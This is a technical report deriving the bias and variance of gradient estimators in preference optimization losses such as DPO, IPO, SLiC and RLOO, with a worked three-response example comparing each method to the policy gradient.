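# Bias and Variance of the Gradient Estimators in Preference Optimization Losses

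## Preference losses and gradient estimators: what the reader needs first

Preference optimization trains a language model on comparisons. A person or another model marks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training shifts probability toward responses like the preferred ones. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, have the language model generate responses, and reinforce the ones that score well. Direct preference losses use neither a reward model nor newly generated responses. They turn each comparison into a term of an ordinary loss function, which an optimizer minimizes over a fixed dataset.

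Each training step uses only a few prompts and responses, so it is a random estimate of the step that full information would give. This estimate can have bias, the error that remains after averaging over many repetitions, and variance, the scatter from one repetition to the next. Reinforcement learning researchers have studied both for decades in policy gradients, the estimators central to RLHF. A direct loss also has bias and variance, but they are harder to see in its formula.

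Direct losses and online policy gradients are both widely used in 2026. In the November 2026 version of the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert reports that leading models still rely extensively on direct losses, and recommends that most practitioners start with them because they are simple and perform well. Online policy gradients, which train on responses that the current model has just generated, dominate the training of reasoning models. In the comparisons Lambert cites, they also win at preference tuning, with direct losses "a hair behind". Some recipes use both. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, runs a preference stage on about a million pairs and then a short stage of reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics. Lambert also thinks that the starting model and the data matter far more than the choice among direct losses.

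### From comparisons to a target policy

Each example in a preference dataset contains a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). The language model is a policy $\pi$, a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The mathematics treats each prompt separately, so we can omit $x$ from the notation.

Comparisons carry no scores, and a method needs some assumption about where the labels come from. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. Each response has a hidden reward $R(y)$, and the chance that a judge prefers $y$ to $y'$ depends only on the difference:

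$$p(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(R(y) - R(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. The response with the higher reward is preferred about 73% of the time when the gap is 1, and about 95% of the time when the gap is 3. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, so we can't infer the absolute level of the reward from comparisons.

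The standard objective is to maximize expected reward while staying close to a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before preference training:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log \pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as they diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. The penalty is useful because a learned reward is reliable only for responses similar to those it was trained on. According to *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024), the model's text loses coherence without the penalty.

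This objective has an exact solution, for which Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, give a short proof. Define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

The sum $Z$, the partition function, makes the probabilities add up to one. Now write the reward as $\beta\log e^{R(y)/\beta}$ and fold it into the logarithm of the KL term:

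$$J(\pi) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{\pi(y)}\right] = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{Z\,\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)}\right] = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are equal. So the target policy $\pi^*$ is the unique maximizer of the objective, and the maximum is $\beta\log Z$, the soft value.

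Taking logarithms in the definition of $\pi^*$ gives an identity on which much of the subject rests:

$$R(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \beta\log Z \quad\text{for every } y.$$

The implicit reward of any policy $\pi$ is $\hat r(y) = \beta\log \pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, and its regularized reward is $R(y)-\hat r(y)$. The regularized reward is the same for all responses at the target policy but varies across responses at any other policy with the same support. This variation shows which responses should get more probability and which should get less.

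### The DPO, IPO and SLiC losses

Nobody can compute $Z$ for a language model, since it sums over every possible text. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around it, and the resulting method, DPO, takes its name from the paper. Solve the identity above for the reward:

$$R(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z.$$

Bradley-Terry uses only the difference of two rewards for the same prompt. The term $\beta\log Z$ appears in both, so it cancels:

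$$p(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right).$$

The right-hand side contains only probabilities that a language model can compute, so we can replace $\pi^*$ with the trainable policy and maximize the likelihood of the labels. The loss for one pair is $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta = \hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)$ is the policy's implicit reward difference. A gradient descent step on this loss raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, and the pair gets a larger weight when the policy ranks it wrongly.

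DPO handles one-sided labels poorly. If every label favours $y$ over $y'$, the loss keeps falling as the reward gap $\Delta$ grows, so no finite gap fits the labels perfectly, and the minimizer gives $y'$ probability zero whatever $\beta$ is. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that this can easily happen in small datasets even when true preferences are mixed. With a true preference of 80%, three labels will all favour the better response about half the time.

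Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the Bradley-Terry reward with a win rate: the probability that a response beats one drawn from $\mu$, the distribution that produced the data. A win rate lies between 0 and 1, so it cannot run off to infinity and overwhelm the KL penalty. The IPO loss for a pair is

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{\beta^2}\left(\Delta - \tfrac12\right)^2.$$

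With two responses, a uniform reference and a judge who always picks the same response, DPO drives that response's probability to 100%. IPO stops at $\sigma(1/(2\beta))$, which is 73% for $\beta=0.5$ and 62% for $\beta=1$. The IPO experiments in that paper use problems with three or four possible responses, so they establish the mechanism but not how much it matters for a real language model.

Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) uses the hinge loss from support vector machines. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi et al., 2023) applies the hinge to raw log-probabilities, as $\max(0,\ \delta - \log\pi(y_w) + \log\pi(y_l))$ with a margin $\delta$. It adds a cross-entropy term on a good response, which keeps the model near its starting point without a second copy of the weights. Later work usually puts the reference policy inside the hinge. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference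 Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo et al., 2024) uses this version, which, like DPO and IPO, depends on the pair only through $\Delta$.

| Loss | Formula for one pair | Value of Δ that minimizes it |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ | none, the loss falls forever |
| IPO | $(\Delta-\tfrac12)^2/\beta^2$ | exactly ½ |
| SLiC, with reference policy | $\max(0,\ 1-\Delta)$ | anything from 1 upward |

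*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats all of these losses as one family, in which a binary classification loss is applied to $\Delta$. The paper writes IPO as $(\Delta-1)^2$, so a given $\beta$ in its notation corresponds to half that value in this report.

### Three responses, worked by hand

All of this can be computed for a prompt with only three possible responses. Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards 2.5, 2 and 1, the reference policy is uniform, and $\beta = 0.5$.

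| Response | Reward | Reference probability | $e^{R/\beta}$ | Target probability | Implicit reward at target | Regularized reward at target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 0.333 | 148.4 | 0.705 | 0.375 | 2.125 |
| B | 2 | 0.333 | 54.6 | 0.260 | −0.125 | 2.125 |
| C | 1 | 0.333 | 7.4 | 0.035 | −1.125 | 2.125 |

Every entry in the last column equals the soft value, as the identity implies. The uniform reference has $J = 1.833$, its average reward with no KL penalty. A policy that always answers A has a reward of 2.5 and a KL penalty of $0.5\log 3 \approx 0.549$, so its $J$ is 1.951. The target policy has the highest $J$ of the three, 2.125.

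Under Bradley-Terry, a judge prefers A to B with probability 0.62, B to C with probability 0.73, and A to C with probability 0.82. DPO's formula gives the same probabilities at the target policy. For example, A's implicit reward exceeds B's by 0.5, and $\sigma(0.5)\approx 0.62$.

### The score, REINFORCE and the baseline

Training adjusts a policy's parameters $\theta$ in small steps to increase $J$. The exact gradient is a sum over all possible responses, so in practice the training code samples a few responses and averages their gradient estimates. An estimator is unbiased if its average over all possible samples equals the quantity it estimates. Its variance is the average squared distance between the estimate and the estimator's mean. Averaging over more samples reduces the variance but does not remove a bias present in each sample's estimate.

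The basic building block is the score, $\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y)$: the direction in parameter space that makes response $y$ more likely. Since $\nabla\pi(y) = \pi(y)\nabla\log\pi(y)$, the average score over the policy's own samples is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\nabla\log\pi(y)] = \sum_y \nabla\pi(y) = \nabla\sum_y\pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

Probabilities always sum to one, so pushing every response up in proportion to how often it occurs pushes nowhere.

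The same substitution turns the gradient of $J$ into an average that sampling can estimate:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\big(R(y)-\hat r(y)\big)\nabla\log\pi(y)\Big].$$

The implicit reward depends on $\theta$, but differentiating it only adds $-\beta$ times the average score, which is zero. The resulting estimator is REINFORCE, which Williams introduced in 1992. It samples a response, multiplies its score by its regularized reward, and uses the product as the update direction.

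REINFORCE is unbiased and often very noisy. In the example all three rewards are positive, so each sampled response gets a push upward, C included, and only the average over many samples reveals that C should fall. The cure is a baseline $b$, a number that the estimator subtracts from the reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\big(R(y)-\hat r(y)-b\big)\nabla\log\pi(y)\Big].$$

The extra term is $-b$ times the average score, which is zero, so the baseline does not change the mean. This argument requires two conditions. First, the baseline must not depend on the response whose score it multiplies, a condition that *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) includes in its statement of the estimator. Second, the responses must be on-policy, meaning sampled from the current policy. If they are off-policy, the average score is generally not zero and a baseline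 can shift the mean.

We can compute how much a baseline helps by giving each response its own adjustable logit (the number that a softmax converts into a probability) and starting at the uniform reference, where implicit rewards are zero. The true gradient on the three logits is (0.222, 0.056, −0.278). Without a baseline, a single-sample estimate has a variance of 2.37. Subtracting the average reward of 1.833 reduces the variance 18-fold, to 0.13, without changing the estimate's mean. At the target policy, all regularized rewards equal 2.125, so using that value as the baseline makes every single-sample estimate zero.

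Other ways of reducing variance do introduce bias. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), for years the default algorithm for RLHF, trains a second network to predict future reward and can use its predictions in place of observed outcomes. Ahmadian and colleagues varied how much PPO relied on these predictions while training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Reward was highest at the setting with the least bias and most variance, and it fell steadily as they accepted more bias to reduce variance. They attribute this to the pretrained model already concentrating its probability on few continuations, which keeps gradient variance low. The result is for online training from a strong starting model and may not hold for training on a dataset of responses the model didn't generate.

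### RLOO and importance sampling

A good baseline should know how hard the prompt is, since a reward of 2 may be excellent for one prompt and poor for another. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) exists to supply such a baseline without training a network to predict it. The model samples $k$ responses to the same prompt, and the baseline for each is the mean regularized reward of the others. Writing $\tilde R = R - \hat r$ for the regularized reward, the estimator is

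$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left[\tilde R(y_i) - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\tilde R(y_j)\right]\nabla\log\pi(y_i).$$

If the uniform policy draws A and C, A's baseline is 1 and C's is 2.5, so A's score is multiplied by +1.5 and C's by −1.5. The estimator stays unbiased because a response never enters its own baseline. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a mathematical review, lists two advantages of this estimator, lower memory use than methods with a value network and lower variance than plain REINFORCE. It requires more samples per prompt.

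Importance sampling exists so that training can use responses which the current policy did not generate. It rests on a rewriting of averages:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[f(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,f(y)\right].$$

Responses that are more likely under $\pi$ than under $\mu$ get more weight, and the others get less. The correction is exact on average provided that $\mu$ gives some probability to everything $\pi$ might produce, but it can have high variance. To represent the uniform policy with samples from the target policy of the example, C needs a weight of about 9.5. C turns up only about once in 28 draws, so most small batches miss it and the rest give it too much weight. The problem is worse for text because the ratio for a whole response is a product of one ratio per token. Practical methods therefore control the weights. PPO clips the ratio to a narrow band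 around 1, and self-normalized importance sampling divides the weights by their sum, which adds a little bias but makes the estimate more stable.

Direct losses contain no such ratio. They average over whatever pairs the dataset holds, and the responses in those pairs can be very different from what the model being trained would write. According to Lambert, the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took chosen responses from Qwen 3 32B and rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B, so neither response in a pair came from the model being trained.

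### Gradient bias and target bias

A gradient estimator can be biased in two senses, and confusing them leads to bad choices of loss. It has *gradient bias* if its average step at the current policy differs from $\nabla J$ there. It has *target bias* if its average step at $\pi^*$ is not zero, so that training settles somewhere else.

Gradient bias can occur alone, as when RLOO's baseline for each response is the mean of all $k$ rewards, including that response's own. The average step is then $(k-1)/k$ times its correct size, or half with two responses per prompt. It still points in the right direction and is zero at the same policy, so a larger learning rate fully corrects the bias.

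Online DPO applies the DPO loss to fresh pairs from the current policy. Calandriello and colleagues prove that under Bradley-Terry the target policy $\pi^*$ is a stationary point of this procedure. This is because at $\pi^*$ the predicted preference probability equals the true one for each pair, so the average step is zero whichever pairs are sampled. The same reasoning applies to DPO on a fixed dataset. Away from $\pi^*$, the average step differs from the policy gradient. At the uniform reference of the example, the average step is (0.049, 0.012, −0.061) and the true gradient is (0.222, 0.056, −0.278). The two have almost the same direction, but the step is less than a quarter as long.

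IPO has target bias relative to $\pi^*$. On pairs drawn uniformly from A, B and C, with $\beta=0.5$, it converges to about (0.431, 0.346, 0.223), whereas $\pi^*$ is (0.705, 0.260, 0.035). IPO still meets its own objective, which rewards win rates rather than Bradley-Terry scores. Calandriello and colleagues show that online IPO follows, on average, the exact policy gradient of a different objective, in which the policy competes against a copy of itself. Most of the gap in this example is a difference of scale. Lowering IPO's $\beta$ to about 0.11 would give (0.706, 0.259, 0.035), because the win rate is nearly linear in the reward when reward gaps are modest. When the gaps are large, win rates saturate and no single $\beta$ recovers $\pi^*$.

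Gradient bias affects the path and speed of optimization, so tuning or longer training may make up for it. It still matters because real runs stop long before they converge. Target bias, however, remains regardless of the amount of data or the learning rate.

Freedom from target bias makes $\pi^*$ a stationary point, but not necessarily the only one. Suppose the dataset compares only A with B. DPO then fixes the ratio of their probabilities at $e \approx 2.72$ but does not constrain the probability of C. The policy (0.366, 0.134, 0.5) therefore fits the data as well as the target policy does, even though it gives half the probability to C, the worst response. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues construct the same failure for IPO. They recover a unique solution only by assuming that the dataset's responses cover everything the reference policy can produce, which no finite collection of text does.

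## Writing a preference loss as a weighted gradient

DPO, IPO and SLiC all depend on a pair only through the implicit reward difference. For any such loss, the training step on a pair is a number, called the pair weight, times the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. These losses differ only in the pair weight. RLOO with two samples uses the same score difference, so the losses can be compared with a policy gradient. To do this, we differentiate the loss, read off the pair weight, average over the random label, and compare the result with the policy gradient for the same pair.

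### Reading off the pair weight

Write the loss for one labelled pair as $f(\Delta)$, where $\Delta = \hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)$. The reference policy is fixed, so the gradient of $\Delta$ is $\beta$ times the difference of the two scores. By the chain rule, the gradient descent step is

$$-\nabla f(\Delta) = \underbrace{-\beta f'(\Delta)}_{\text{pair weight}}\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w) - \nabla\log\pi(y_l)\big].$$

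A positive weight raises the probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one, and a negative weight lowers it. The numbers in this table are for $\beta = 0.5$.

| Loss | Pair weight | Δ = −2 | Δ = 0 | Δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)$ | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| IPO | $(1-2\Delta)/\beta$ | 10 | 2 | −10 |
| SLiC, with reference policy | $\beta$ if $\Delta<1$, otherwise 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

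Only the pattern along each row matters, because the learning rate absorbs any constant multiple. DPO's weight never exceeds $\beta$ and shrinks as the policy comes to agree with the label, but it never reaches zero. IPO's weight is linear and unbounded, so a badly misranked pair can dominate a batch. It changes sign at $\Delta = \tfrac12$, above which the loss pushes $\Delta$ back down. SLiC's weight is constant up to $\Delta=1$ and zero beyond. Tang and colleagues conclude from the tail behavior of these losses that IPO and SLiC hold the policy closer to the reference than DPO does at the same $\beta$.

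Some datasets record a reward for each response, such as a reward model's score or the result of a unit test. A loss can then use the reward difference $D = R(y) - R(y')$ instead of a label. The squared loss $(D-\Delta)^2/(2\beta)$ has pair weight $D - \Delta$. *DeepVideo-R1* (2025) uses REBEL, a method of this kind, as a baseline and describes it as regression on the raw reward gap. *Contrastive Policy Gradient* (Flet-Berliac, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) proposes a loss with the same gradient as this squared loss, and shows that IPO is a special case in which every observed win counts as a reward gap of exactly ½.

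### Averaging over the label

A judge who prefers $y$ to $y'$ 62% of the time will still mark $y'$ as the winner in 38% of comparisons, and the step then points the other way. To find the average step, fix the order of the two responses. Let $p = p(y\succ y')$, let $\Delta = \hat r(y)-\hat r(y')$, and let $g = \nabla\log\pi(y)-\nabla\log\pi(y')$. If $w$ is the pair weight as a function of the implicit reward difference, the average step is

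$$\big[p\,w(\Delta) - (1-p)\,w(-\Delta)\big]\,g.$$

For DPO the bracket is $\beta$ times $p\,\sigma(-\Delta) - (1-p)\,\sigma(\Delta)$. Substituting $\sigma(-\Delta) = 1-\sigma(\Delta)$ cancels the products, and the same algebra works for IPO:

$$\text{DPO:}\quad \beta\,\big[p - \sigma(\Delta)\big]\,g \qquad\qquad \text{IPO:}\quad \tfrac{2}{\beta}\,\big[p - \tfrac12 - \Delta\big]\,g.$$

Each bracket is a residual, the gap between the preference in the data and the preference the policy implies. DPO compares two probabilities, while IPO compares $p-\tfrac12$ with the implicit reward difference itself. The loss on reward differences has no random label, and its pair weight $D-\Delta$ is already a residual.

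SLiC does not fit this pattern because its average weight does not shrink as the policy approaches the data. The weight is $\beta(2p-1)$ while $\Delta$ is between −1 and 1, and it changes sign once $\Delta$ exceeds 1. When the data contain only one pair of responses, a 51% preference and a 99% preference therefore produce the same final gap. On pairs drawn uniformly from the three responses of the running example, SLiC settles with A's implicit reward one unit above B's and B's one unit above C's. The resulting policy is (0.867, 0.117, 0.016), whereas the target policy is (0.705, 0.260, 0.035). The SLiC policy ranks the responses correctly but does not reflect that B beats C more clearly than A beats B.

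Summing over the pairs that contain a response gives the net effect on that response. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves that a small DPO step raises a response's probability when its true win rate against the responses it is paired with in the data exceeds the win rate the policy implies. The change in log-probability is proportional to the difference between the two rates. In the example, the policy starts uniform, so it implies a 50% win rate for every response. The true win rates against the other two responses are 72% for A, 55% for B and 23% for C, so A's probability rises, B's rises slightly and C's falls.

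This account treats each response as separately adjustable, but in a neural network related responses share parameters. When Kim and colleagues took one step on a single pair, the step also raised the probability of a third response similar in meaning to the winner. On a larger dataset, many winning responses lost probability. The residual sets how strongly the update pushes along $g$, but the effect on a response also depends on how its score overlaps with the scores of the other responses.

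The averaged step describes training across many similar pairs, or training in which fresh labels keep arriving. Repeated passes over one small, fixed dataset can depart from it, because most pairs in fixed datasets appear once with one label, so $p$ is in effect 1 for the recorded winner. Online training can compute the average directly. In their online experiments, Calandriello and colleagues used a preference model to estimate $p$ for each pair and weighted the two possible labellings of the loss by $p$ and $1-p$, which removes the randomness of the label from the gradient.

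The residuals also explain why DPO and IPO need different values of $\beta$. Near the reference policy, $\Delta$ is small and $\sigma(\Delta)\approx \tfrac12+\tfrac{\Delta}{4}$, so DPO's residual is approximately $p-\tfrac12-\tfrac{\Delta}{4}$. This is IPO's residual with $\beta$ divided by four. Tang and colleagues show more generally that every smooth loss in their family behaves like IPO with a rescaled $\beta$ close to the reference. This agrees with Calandriello and colleagues' tuning on a summarization task, where the best $\beta$ was 5 for online DPO and 1 for online IPO, on a grid with no value between 1 and 5. The rescaling is also why IPO needed a $\beta$ of about 0.11 in the example to imitate a target policy defined with 0.5.

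### The same form in two-sample RLOO

With two samples, RLOO's baseline for each response is the regularized reward of the other. Its estimate is

$$\tfrac12\big[\tilde R(y)-\tilde R(y')\big]\nabla\log\pi(y) + \tfrac12\big[\tilde R(y')-\tilde R(y)\big]\nabla\log\pi(y') = \tfrac12\,(D-\Delta)\,g,$$

because the difference of the regularized rewards is the reward difference minus the implicit reward difference. This is again a residual times a difference of scores. It is half the step of the squared loss on reward differences.

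Averaging this expression over independent pairs from the current policy gives $\nabla J$. The product expands into four terms. Two of them multiply a regularized reward by the score of the same response, and each averages to $\nabla J$. The other two multiply it by the score of an independent response, and average to zero because the score has mean zero. The sum is therefore $2\nabla J$, which the factor ½ reduces to $\nabla J$. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) derives the policy gradient in this pairwise form, and *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) does so with the KL penalty included. *Learning Robotic World Models with Semantic and Visual Feedback* (2026) shows that a policy gradient with a group-mean baseline is also a sum over pairs of reward difference times score difference, for a group of any size.

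Now suppose that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, so that $p = \sigma(D)$. DPO's residual becomes $\sigma(D)-\sigma(\Delta)$, the difference of one function at two points. By the mean value theorem it equals the slope of the sigmoid at some point $\xi$ between $\Delta$ and $D$, times $D-\Delta$. So DPO's average step for a pair is

$$\beta\,\big[\sigma(D)-\sigma(\Delta)\big]\,g = 2\beta\,\sigma'(\xi)\cdot\tfrac12\,(D-\Delta)\,g.$$

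This is RLOO's step for the same pair times the factor $2\beta\,\sigma'(\xi)$. The factor is always positive, so for any single pair the two methods push in the same direction. The slope $\sigma'(\xi)$ is 0.25 at zero, 0.045 at 3 and 0.0025 at 6, so DPO gives less weight to pairs with lopsided preferences. If a pair's true reward gap is 6 and its implicit gap has reached 5, RLOO's residual is 1 but DPO's is 0.004, because those gaps correspond to preference probabilities of 99.8% and 99.3%.

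### When the factor changes only the speed

If the slope is about the same for every pair, a larger learning rate compensates for it and DPO follows the policy gradient's direction. The slope is roughly constant when the reward gaps and the implicit gaps are both below about 1, because the sigmoid's slope there lies between 0.20 and 0.25.

When the slopes differ, the pairs get different weights in the sum, which can change the direction of the total. The table shows the average push on the three logits at the uniform start. The DPO rows omit the factor $\beta$.

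| Estimator and rewards | A | B | C | B's push relative to C's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, rewards 2.5, 2, 1 | 0.222 | 0.056 | −0.278 | 0.20 |
| DPO, rewards 2.5, 2, 1 | 0.098 | 0.024 | −0.122 | 0.20 |
| RLOO, rewards 10, 8, 4 | 0.889 | 0.222 | −1.111 | 0.20 |
| DPO, rewards 10, 8, 4 | 0.195 | 0.022 | −0.218 | 0.10 |
| DPO, higher reward always wins | 0.222 | 0 | −0.222 | 0 |

With the original rewards, the two directions differ by about a tenth of a degree, so in practice the methods differ only in speed. Multiplying the rewards by four leaves RLOO's direction unchanged but halves DPO's push on the middle response relative to its push on the worst. The reward gaps are now 6 between A and C and 2 between A and B, but the corresponding preferences are 99.8% and 88%. DPO's residual for A against C is therefore only 1.3 times its residual for A against B, while for RLOO the ratio is 3.

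The angle between the two directions is still only 5.5 degrees, and with three equally likely responses the signs always agree at the start. With four responses, they can differ. Suppose the rewards are 8, 2, 0 and 0 and the policy is uniform. The average reward is 2.5, so the policy gradient lowers the probability of the response with reward 2, while DPO raises it. DPO does so because that response beats each of the two worst 88% of the time, and its loss to the best response counts as only one loss, however large the reward gap. With $\beta=0.5$, the target policy gives this response a probability of about six in a million, so DPO must later reverse the early increase, which may never happen if training stops early.

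A neural network trained on many prompts also combines pairs from different prompts in one gradient. Even if each prompt had only two responses, the weighting factor would give less weight to prompts where one response is obviously better and more to prompts where the judge is nearly undecided. Whether that is desirable depends on whether the close calls in the data are informative or mostly noise.

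For these reasons, a falling DPO loss does not guarantee a rising reward. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) lists this as a weakness of DPO, and the loss's lack of assumptions about how the responses were produced as a strength.

### Labels that discard the size of the gap

The mean value argument holds only if labels are random and follow Bradley-Terry. Many pipelines instead score two responses with a reward model and always mark the higher one as chosen. Then $p$ is 1 whether the scores differ by 0.01 or 10. In the last row of the table, the push on B falls to zero because B has one certain win and one certain loss. The solution also changes, because DPO cannot fit these one-sided labels with any finite gap.

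One remedy is to restore the reward gap as a weight. In *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) work on route planning and knapsack problems, where a program can compute the exact value of every candidate solution. They prove that, for pairs drawn from the current policy, the distance between the preference gradient and the policy gradient is at most the average mismatch between the two gradients' pair weights, multiplied by a bound on the length of $g$. Their method multiplies the loss on each pair by $1+\lambda d$, where $d$ is the pair's reward gap divided by the average gap in the batch.

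The loss they trained with also includes each pair once in the wrong order, with weight 1. This gives every pair a finite best margin, which grows with the logarithm of $1+\lambda d$. It also makes the weight-1 parts cancel at the uniform start, so the net weight of a pair is proportional to its reward gap and the step is exactly parallel to RLOO's. The method beat both unweighted preference optimization and policy-gradient baselines across four kinds of problem. Zhang and colleagues say that their bound motivates the weighting but guarantees neither a higher reward nor convergence. For language models, weighting by the gap would also amplify the errors in a learned reward model's gaps.

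Feng and colleagues argue that DPO on pairs from the current policy follows a gradient misaligned with $\nabla J$. To compensate, they keep the loss but change how pairs are sampled. Some pairs still come from the current policy. For the rest, one response comes from a version of the policy tilted towards high implicit reward and the other from a version tilted towards low. A pair then appears in proportion to $1/\sigma'(\Delta)$, which cancels the shrinking slope to first order. The remaining error is at most a constant times the average squared residual $(D-\Delta)^2$.

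The paper's experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on preference labels from a separate reward model. A simplified version of the sampler reached higher reward at lower KL divergence than the alternatives, and it cut annotation and computing costs by over 40% in the version of DPO that collects new data after each epoch. However, the sampler cannot repair the distortion in the table, because all implicit rewards are zero at the reference policy, so the tilted policies are the same as the current one and the sampler changes nothing. The correction takes effect only after the policy has moved, and it is accurate only when the implicit gaps are already close to the true ones.

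### When the factor changes the solution

If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, DPO has no target bias, whatever the pair weights, because every residual is zero at the target policy. The weights affect the result when no available policy makes all the residuals zero at once. This can happen because the network can't represent the target policy or because no single reward fits the preferences. Training then trades off errors across pairs, and the weights determine which pairs the policy fits best.

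Noisy rewards produce a related problem. An agent that operates software may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next with the same plan, and a comparison then depends on luck as well as on quality. de Vries, Lawrence and Dai (2026), in *Follow the Winners*, calculate the effect for rewards with Gaussian noise. Let a response have mean reward $\mu$ and noise of standard deviation $s$, and let it compete against a pool of rewards with mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $s_0$. DPO in effect treats its reward as

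$$\mu_0 + (\mu-\mu_0)\,\frac{s_0}{\sqrt{s_0^2+s^2}}.$$

When the noise is as large as the spread of the pool, the response keeps only 71% of its advantage or disadvantage. Very noisy responses all look average, so bad ones look better than they are. GRPO, a policy gradient method that uses a group's mean reward as its baseline, avoids this bias because its weighting is linear, and noise with mean zero averages out of a linear expression.

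De Vries and colleagues tested both methods on a problem with a best option of mean reward 10 and a distractor with mean reward 0 and increasingly noisy outcomes. As the noise grew, DPO stopped favoring the best option. GRPO continued to favor it, but only when they lowered its learning rate to match the noise. DPO did better when the rewards had very heavy tails, remaining stable while GRPO did not. The bounded weight that distorts DPO's solution also limits the effect of a few extreme rewards.

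### Online IPO as self-play

IPO's residual contains a win probability where RLOO's contains a reward, which is why online IPO follows the policy gradient of a different objective. Let both responses come from the current policy, and let $p(y\succ\pi)$ be the probability that $y$ beats a fresh response from the policy. Swapping $y$ and $y'$ changes the sign of both the residual and the score difference, so the two scores in $g$ contribute equally. Any part of the residual that does not depend on $y$ multiplies a score with average zero and drops out. The average step becomes

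$$\tfrac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\Big[\big(p(y\succ y')-\tfrac12-\Delta\big)\,g\Big] = \tfrac{4}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\big(p(y\succ\pi)-\hat r(y)\big)\nabla\log\pi(y)\Big].$$

The right-hand side is the REINFORCE gradient with the win rate in place of the reward. Calandriello and colleagues interpret it as self-play in a two-player game. Each player chooses a policy and receives the probability that its response wins, minus its own KL penalty and plus the opponent's. In self-play a policy climbs its own payoff against a frozen copy of itself, and online IPO takes the same average step up to a constant factor. Its stationary point is the game's Nash equilibrium, a policy that neither player can improve on alone:

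$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(p(y\succ\pi)/\beta\big).$$

The policy appears on both sides because responses are compared against the policy's own responses. In the running example, the equilibrium is (0.432, 0.344, 0.224), almost the same as the (0.431, 0.346, 0.223) that IPO reaches on uniformly drawn pairs. The difference can be larger when preferences are cyclic, as in rock-paper-scissors, because how good a response is then depends on which response it is compared with.

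Online DPO has no such equivalence. It is stationary when each response's true win rate against the policy equals the one its implicit rewards predict:

$$\sum_{y'}\pi(y')\big[p(y\succ y') - \sigma(\Delta)\big] = 0 \quad\text{for every } y.$$

The target policy satisfies this condition under Bradley-Terry, but the equilibrium of the game generally does not. With two responses, DPO settles where $\sigma(\Delta)=p$ and IPO where $\Delta=p-\tfrac12$. For an 80% preference, $\Delta$ is 1.39 under DPO and 0.30 under IPO, and the two agree only when the judge is indifferent ($p=\tfrac12$). Calandriello et al. prove this for two responses and find an exception in rock-paper-scissors preferences with a uniform reference, where symmetry keeps both methods at the uniform policy.

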